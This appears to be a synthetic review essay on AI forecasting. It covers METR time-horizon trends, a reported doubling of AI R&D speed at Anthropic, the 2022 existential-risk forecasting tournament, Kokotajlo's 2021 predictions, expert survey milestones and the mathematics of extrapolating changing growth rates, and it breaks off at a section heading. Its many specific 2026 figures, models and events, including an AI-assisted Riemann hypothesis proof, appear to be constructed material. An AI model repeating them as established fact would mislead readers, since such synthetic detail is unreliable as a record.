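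Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the horizon predicted from a model's ECI score was 33 times the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. If the companies' figures reflect people who know the work well, the difference METR found between contractors and maintainers would account for a factor of 5 to 18 of that gap. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. This is stronger evidence against the benchmark trend, because a constant difference between contractors and staff would not affect growth, but it covers only four months at one company.

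### Conflicting accounts in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the main dispute was whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at that question. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining internal data. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors.

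Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

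*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in its public risk report in August, but called a higher factor plausible in the private version. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

In a rough check using Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose 1.7 times as fast, by 22.4 points a year, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over the same periods, growth in the best score from any company sped up by a factor of only 1.2. Anthropic had been three points behind the leader in September 2025, so some of its gain was catching up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that catching up, chance and an unusually large increase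 in training compute might explain an earlier jump in Anthropic's results.

The result depends heavily on the end date. The data run to mid-August 2026, and no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by then. Measured to that date, Anthropic's rate was 1.4 times the earlier one, and the frontier's had not risen. These scores leave out the unreleased models that METR could see, so they don't refute its estimate, but they show that a speed-up of this size is hard to confirm from less than a year of public releases.

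If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more compute and better methods. If each supplies half and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the output with the same experiments requires nine times as much work. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, settles on roughly tenfold after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimated twelvefold. The two figures are close, but the calculation depends on several guesses and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

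The figures on everyday use inside Google are less dramatic. Naam takes them from Google DeepMind's model card (a technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon, and argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts assume.

This does not directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR judged how fast models were improving on well-specified tasks, while Naam compared the length of tasks AI could handle in ordinary work. A company's models could improve twice as fast as before and still manage only short tasks in ordinary work. The 41-fold gap for Google is a difference in level, so it cannot show whether Google's models were improving faster or slower than in earlier years.

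## How forecasts from 2020 to 2023 turned out

The best AI models improved faster after early 2024 than before, so forecasters who expected the earlier rate to continue were likely to be too cautious. Most forecasters were too cautious about mathematics and programming, but they were more often too optimistic about factories, vehicles and new energy technology.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in four stages: alone, in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, in mixed teams, and then after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more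 accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. For four AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
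| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the benchmark probabilities are for a score at least as high as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. The experts averaged 30% on the three benchmarks, which could be bad luck because all three scores depend on the same general progress in language models. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' average of 12%.

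Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

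In both subjects, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may come as much from optimism about technology in their own field as from knowledge of AI. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

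### Why simple rules were hard to beat

The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile, so the participants were not simply bad at forecasting.

The institute attributes this result to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. On unlikely events, a no-change rule can score better than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Suppose there are ten independent events, each with a 5% chance of happening, and forecasts are scored by squared error. If none of the events happen, forecasting 5% for each gives a total error of 0.025, while the no-change forecast of 0% has no error. There is a 60% chance of this outcome, so the rule usually scores better.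 Over many such sets it does worse on average, because each event that does happen adds a full point to its error, but 38 questions are too few to show this reliably.

The same rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks. In October 2022, it would have forecast that the MATH record would stay at 50.3%, but by June 2023 the record was 69.6%. A rule's success across all subjects is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in a fast-changing field.

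The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. Weak evidence suggests the median was also slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament was also meant to test whether debate would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially about distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

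Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore little evidence that their more pessimistic long-range forecasts are right. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the next set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

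### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad result also settled an older disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. In November 2021 they looked for a question to which they would predict different answers, and they published their forecasts in early 2022.

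The Olympiad has six problems over two days, and a contestant can usually win gold by solving five. Christiano at first gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025. He raised this to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. AI would have four attempts, from 2022 to 2025, and in a lucky year the problems might be of kinds that suit machines, such as geometry. He gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem under contest conditions. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI able to win gold would exist by the end of 2025.

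Other people forecast the same event, though not in exactly the same words.

| Forecaster | When | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market | Early 2022 | 40–58% |
| Yudkowsky | Early 2022 | 16% |
| Christiano | Early 2022 | 8% |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | 8.6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% |

The Manifold range comes from one trader who thought the price was much too high and bet it down from 58% to 40%. The market was new and its early prices were erratic, so this is weak evidence that the crowd knew better. Still, a higher forecast was clearly possible at the time. One commenter, who had won a silver medal at the 2016 Olympiad, argued that programs could already solve most of the geometry problems and would soon solve the easier problems in other subjects.

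In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access.

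There was some dispute over the terms. In a comment on the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had been forecasting an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of the year. Christiano eventually agreed that the answer was yes.

Yudkowsky won, although he had given an AI only a 16% chance of winning gold, compared with Christiano's 8%. They had agreed beforehand to score the result in bits, so Yudkowsky scored log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. One bit means that someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Christiano later wrote that it would be reasonable to adjust much less, because neither had thought about the question very carefully.

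Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Slightly different problems could have meant a silver medal or a much more impressive gold. The forecasts of 2% and 8% were still too low, because by 2025 a gold medal depended on which problems came up rather than on any great advance.

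### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, made a much broader forecast in *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021). He wrote his best guess about 2022, treated it as fact to guess what would happen in 2023, and continued this way to 2026. A story like this is almost certain to be wrong somewhere because each guess depends on the ones before it. Kokotajlo did not claim to be confident about every detail.

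Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Over half the predictions were right, but the share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Spicer gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.

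Two other gradings cover the later years as well. Scott Alexander graded the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and Collier (2026) went through it with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The next table draws on all three gradings.

| Year | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New models make GPT-3 look like GPT-1 | Kokotajlo had expected somewhat better public models by that December | Slightly too fast |
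| 2023 | Revenue repays training costs within about a year | OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate in mid-2024 was the same | Right |
| 2024 | The United States restricts chip exports to China | It did so in late 2022 | Right, but too slow |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | The shortage got worse | Too fast |
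| 2024–26 | AI propaganda helps to split the internet into political camps | Little sign of this | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Letting models work for longer matters more than making them bigger | Developers turned to reasoning models and agents | Right |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 | Too slow |
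| 2026 | AI assistants become useful, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Both happened, with more users than he expected | Right, but too slow |

The most impressive prediction is about letting models work for longer. In 2021 the usual way to improve a language model was to make it larger. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was. A model that predicts text well can learn to write it, which gives a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself before answering, which is now called chain of thought. Several copies can then divide up a job and check each other's work. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and developers now build similar ones, called agents.

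He was right about agents but wrong about how developers would train them. He expected language models to learn from playing many games, with Diplomacy as the main example. Developers instead trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but admits he should have worked out the cost. Processing video is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

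He is less sure why the propaganda prediction failed. Governments and political campaigns may have been slower to use the technology than he feared, or technology companies may have become less interested in steering political debate. He also thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed. That makes the prediction very hard to score, but he accepts that he was probably wrong.

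Vague wording leaves room for disagreement about other predictions too. Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. Spicer counted this among the most impressive hits, while Collier pointed out that some developers did train bigger ones. Spicer thought one of the clearest misses was a prediction that excitement about AI would fade in 2024, but a commenter thought that prediction was completely right.

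Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers still discuss this story because so much of it came true. Its record therefore looks better than it would if someone had chosen the forecaster in advance. The graders were also not all independent, because Kokotajlo graded his own story and Alexander, another grader, had helped him write his next forecast. Some of the predictions were also less unusual than they now seem. One reader replied with a list of predictions that took half an hour to make, and correctly expected that a model would be able to pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam in 2023.

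Kokotajlo's next forecast is a fairer test because people were watching from the start. *AI 2027*, which he and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development within about two years. His own organisation, the AI Futures Project, scored the first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. His 2021 story had mostly underestimated how fast capabilities would improve.

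### Survey milestones in December 2026

The surveys of 2022 and 2023 asked researchers about much more specific achievements. To avoid picking only the striking ones, the table below includes all seven tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023. Their paper gives exact dates for only some milestones, so most forecasts in the table are ranges inferred from the text and the order of tasks in the chart. For each task, AI has to do the whole job from a short description.

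| Task | Date of 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve an open language model by further training | By 2028 | Feasible |
| Build a website that handles payments | By 2028 | Feasible |
| Find and fix a security flaw in widely used open-source software | By 2033 | Feasible |
| Repeat a published machine-learning study | After 2033 | Probably feasible |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a top conference | Between 2033 and 2047 | Unclear |
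| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Between 2033 and 2047 | Not feasible |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | After 2047 | Done in November 2026 |

The last row shows the clearest miss. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Its proof with AI came more than 20 years before the date by which researchers had given such a result a 50% chance. The survey's wording rules out further human input, so whether the proof strictly counts depends on how much people contributed to it.

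Researchers had expected AI to be able to wire a house before it solved a mathematical problem of this kind, but it solved one first. They had also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers physical work too, to come before such a solution. AI still can't do many ordinary physical jobs.

The first two tasks seem safe to call feasible in the survey's sense, since models can now complete many software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. There is also direct evidence that AI can find security flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to a November 2026 report in Infosecurity Magazine.

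Research papers are a harder case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. This suggests that AI can handle the engineering in a study better than the judgement.

Another of the surveys' milestones was for AI to routinely choose and prove, without help, theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. The combined forecast again lay between 2033 and 2047. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how she decided by the summer that she had been wrong, then checked and found the case less clear. Even if a journal accepts such a paper, AI would have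 to produce them regularly to meet the milestone.

None of the forecast dates for the seven tasks has passed, so none of those forecasts could yet have proved too optimistic. The same is true of the surveys' robotics tasks. Researchers thought there was an even chance that, before 2033, a robot would be able to fold laundry as fast as a shop worker, and an even chance that one would be able to assemble any Lego set. These forecasts may still prove too optimistic.

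### Forecasts that were too fast

In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could replace truck drivers by 2027. By 2023 that date had moved past 2033, so researchers evidently thought the 2016 date was too early. They also gave later dates for replacing surgeons and shop assistants. Most of the individual tasks from the 2016 survey had later dates too, though this is weaker evidence because AI may already have mastered some of them.

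Chip factories, carbon capture and self-driving cars all need equipment that takes years to build and test. Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that people who expect rapid AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed. He accepted that he had been wrong about factories, but said he had never predicted robots everywhere and had correctly expected that self-driving cars would not arrive. If anything, he thought he had underestimated how quickly people would start using AI.

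His point about use is sound, because people can start using a chatbot without anyone building them a new machine. But he was not quite right about cars, since driverless taxis already made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been both too high and too low. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* puts the best figure at $60 billion. If revenue doubles every year, it will reach $100 billion about nine months later than he predicted. In December 2024 Cotra forecast the following year's benchmark scores and AI revenue. Planned Obsolescence reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about the scores and much too pessimistic about the revenue.

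The tournament's broader economic questions from 2022, on employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy, do not resolve until 2030. Kokotajlo wrote that AI would have no effect on economic growth by 2026, and now thinks this was slightly too cautious.

The boldest predictions about general intelligence have also failed so far. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not. Kokotajlo says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some others at the leading companies had expected artificial general intelligence by now, but that they were far outnumbered by people who had dismissed the idea for years. Someone who decided in 2023 to always believe the fastest forecast would still have been wrong about some of the most important questions.

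### Whether forecasters have adjusted

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which shows whether forecasters learned from these results. It began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. About once a month, the institute asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public a new set of questions. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

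Readers can easily misunderstand such surveys, as one early question shows. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

Critics noticed that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match in 2030, not how probable each outcome was. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for "rapid" while thinking that rapid progress had no chance of happening. An expected share of votes equals a probability only if everyone on the panel is sure to agree once the facts are known.

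The institute corrected its report by early December 2025 and now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid description.

The critics also objected that even the slow description included a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and some homes have robots that load the dishwasher. Respondents who expected less still had to choose one of the three descriptions. An institute staff member replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some panellists thought the slow description had already come true. Both points are fair, but they mean the answers depended on how people saw AI in 2025 as well as on what they expected by 2030.

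Most of the panel's questions are easier to score. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question the following year. The median expert was right that AI would probably help solve one of the problems, but did not expect it nearly so soon, since 60% spread evenly over 15 years is 4% a year.

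The panel's programming forecast was proved wrong even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a November and December 2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on those problems.

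The test had only 15 problems, so a few more correct answers looked like five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each correct answer adds about 7 points to the score, so a forecast of 14% meant expecting about two correct answers in 2026. The experts were too cautious, but they were off by about three problems, a smaller error than "four or five years" suggests.

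The panel's time-horizon forecasts show more clearly what went wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. According to METR, the best model at that time could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. Panellists forecast what this time horizon would be at the end of the year.

| | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
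|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, 8 May 2026 | 3.1 hours |

The result came out before the survey closed and nearly eight months before the date panellists were forecasting for. It had already passed the public's forecast and was close to the other two forecasts.

The experts and superforecasters seem to have extrapolated an old trend. In March 2025, METR had estimated that time horizons doubled every 212 days. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, that rate gives 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly the median forecast of both groups, though not every panellist will have made this calculation. By January 2026, METR's estimate for models since 2023 had fallen to 131 days, which gives 5.8 hours. Both estimates are for the horizon at 50% success, so these calculations assume that the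 horizon at 80% success grows equally fast.

In January 2026 Cotra made a much higher forecast, a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year, but by early March she already thought this was also clearly too low.

Forecasters have changed their general views a little. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of them changed their answer by no more than one point.

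Superforecasters, who were much more cautious than experts in 2022, now expect slightly faster progress than experts do on some questions. They gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts gave even odds by 2030 and the public by 2037. Even at the old rate of one doubling every 212 days, the length of task AI can complete at that success rate would reach eight hours during 2027, starting from either the April or the May figure. Most experts therefore either expected progress to slow considerably or did not apply the trend they had apparently used for 2026.

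## Forecasting five years ahead when the rate is changing

The experts who forecast AI's time horizon for the end of 2026 seem to have used a growth rate that was already out of date. Forecasting five years ahead is harder because the rate may change again before the target date. How to allow for that depends on the event being forecast. Some events, such as unexpected discoveries, come at unpredictable times, so a forecaster can only estimate how often they happen. Others happen when a measured quantity reaches a threshold, such as when the best model's time horizon passes a working week, so a forecaster can extrapolate its trend.

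### Events that arrive at random

Suppose events of some kind happen r times a year on average, independently of each other. Divide the next T years into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rT/n of containing an event, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). The chance of at least one event is therefore:

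P = 1 − exp(−rT)

Steinhardt used the same formula to estimate the chance of a year without a record-setting language model.

If the rate grows continuously at g a year, it reaches r·exp(gt) after t years. The expected number of events is then the area under that curve instead of rT:

P = 1 − exp(−r(exp(gT) − 1)/g)

A hypothetical kind of breakthrough currently happens 0.1 times a year. If that rate stays constant, the expected number over five years is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 39%. If the rate doubles every two years, the growth rate g is 0.347, the expected number is 1.34, and the chance of at least one is 74%. For someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely, the chance is the average of the two, 57%.

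The current rate is often the least certain input to a forecast, and for rare events this can matter more than not knowing how the rate will grow. For example, one event in the past ten years suggests a rate of 0.1 per year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.47. Even if the rate never changes, the chance of at least one event in the next five years ranges from 3% to 91% across that interval.

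A long-range forecast is also compatible with very different five-year forecasts. In 2025, the expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At a constant rate, that implies a 26% chance within five years. If the rate doubled every two years, the same 60% would imply only a 2% chance within five years, because nearly all the probability would fall near the end of the period. A forecaster who comes to expect acceleration should therefore start from the present rate and let the long-range figure rise.

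### Why release counts mislead

Release counts are easy to find, but their growth equals g only if the average chance that a release brings about the event stays the same. The event's rate is the number of releases per year multiplied by that chance. Suppose developers release 100 models a year and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing the breakthrough. The chance of the breakthrough within five years is then 39%. Releasing another 100 equally promising models a year would raise it to 63%, but it would stay at 39% if the extra models were small variations on existing ones.

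The surge that followed GPT-4 was closer to the second case, since the frontier hardly moved.

Breakthroughs also tend to cluster, like the two Olympiad golds of July 2025, because companies use similar methods and chips. If the hypothetical breakthrough always came in pairs, an average of 0.1 a year would mean one pair every 20 years, and the five-year chance would fall to 22%. Counting the separate occasions when something similar happened is therefore safer than counting models.

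### Extrapolating GPT-4's time horizon

For a quantity on a steady exponential trend, the forecast is the starting value multiplied by 2^(t/d), where t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. GPT-4's time horizon was about five minutes in March 2023. The table projects it forward at two growth rates.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.5 hours | 32 hours |
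| 4 months | 170 hours | 2,700 hours |

The two forecasts for March 2028 are four working days and about 16 months of full-time work. They differ by a factor of 86, although both doubling times are close to estimates METR has published.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. The slower trend would not have reached 27 hours until early 2028, while the faster one was already six times too high. The horizon had grown from five minutes to 27 hours in 44 months, doubling every 5.3 months on average.

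The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so that average is rough. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates rather than timed attempts, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Even the set that METR (2026) introduced in January had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, out of 228. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That would shift the date of reaching a given horizon by about eight months at the slower rate and five at the faster one. An error in the doubling time would affect a five-year forecast far more.

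GPT-4 is also an awkward starting point. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from GPT-4's five minutes to 30 minutes, but going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger gain. A forecaster who measured the growth rate inside that range would have expected too much growth beyond it. Horizons nevertheless kept doubling quickly past 30 minutes, and Fithian's result makes that later growth more impressive.

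### Which curve to continue

METR extrapolates its trend as an exponential because an exponential fitted the data for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. It does not fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because the data show no slowing, and without slowing, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but one may still exist.

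Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which they call superexponential growth. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for any number of doublings can't exceed 3.6/(1 − 0.9), or 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by November 2029. If each takes 5% less time, the limit is 72 months. It is hard to distinguish 5% from 10%, or either from zero, using a few noisy measurements, but a five-year forecast depends on which one is used.

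Even a plain exponential gives a five-year forecast too long to be meaningful. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 2.8 million hours in five years, or 1,400 working years. METR counts only coherent tasks that people could not easily divide among themselves, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task. Hardly any real task would take one person centuries. Over this period, it is more useful to forecast when the horizon will pass a meaningful length, such as a working year.

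### What could change the rate

AI could speed up AI research. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, randomly assigning each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, with a result that a computer can measure, and compared Fable 5 with an older model rather than with no AI. But because of the random assignment, the estimate doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity.

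Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors.) But outsiders can't check METR's finding, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

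A chip shortage could slow growth in training compute. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms multiply that by three, for combined growth of 15-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, the recent rate for AI chips sold, combined growth would fall to 7.5-fold, which is about a quarter slower on a logarithmic scale. If growth in time horizons slowed by the same proportion, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.8. A power shortage would have the same effect.

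Money is less of a constraint while revenue keeps growing. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. All three rates exceed the 2.4-fold growth in training costs. Still, *METR Time Horizons* argues that scaling cannot continue this way much beyond 2030, when it would cost trillions of dollars. A five-year forecast made now therefore has to cover both the current rapid growth and its possible end.

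A temporary burst of faster growth has lasting effects. If the doubling time halves from seven months to three and a half for two years and then returns to seven, horizons stay about ten times longer than they would have been without the burst. A forecaster who correctly predicts the slowdown will still forecast too low if they leave out the extra growth from the burst.

The effect of regulation depends on what it restricts. A compulsory 90-day wait before each release delays every public model by 90 days, but after that the public frontier rises as fast as before. A limit on training compute slows the growth. Many published forecasts leave out regulation, so readers have to allow for it separately. If a forecast gives a milestone a 60% chance without government intervention, and there is a 25% chance of intervention that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45%.

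### The 2025 pilot study

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. They measured progress in effective compute, which grows fourfold if a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance. The question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

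This is a demanding test. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, with compute growing fivefold and algorithmic efficiency twofold. That is a millionfold increase, and achieving it in two years would require 1,000-fold growth a year. If compute still grew only fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 200-fold a year.

| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
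|---|---|---|
| No further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The second row suggests that most of the disagreement was about whether AI would manage such projects. Both groups thought they would learn little from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected AI to saturate it by 2027.

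The experts' median forecast barely changed when they were told to assume success at month-long research, which is odd if they thought automated research was the likely route to acceleration. They may have expected that success anyway. The small change may also be due to chance, because the median of eight answers depends only on the middle two. METR reports that participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude and that they seem to have understood the terms differently. Only five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine-learning research, so the group was not representative either.

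The result is still open, because a two-year period starting as late as the beginning of 2027 could count. The threshold could be reached if the twofold speed-up at Anthropic came on top of the acceleration of 2024, spread to the whole field and lasted two years. A 1.4-fold speed-up would probably fall just short, though this is a rough guess because Epoch AI's index does not go back to 2018.

### The AI Futures Model

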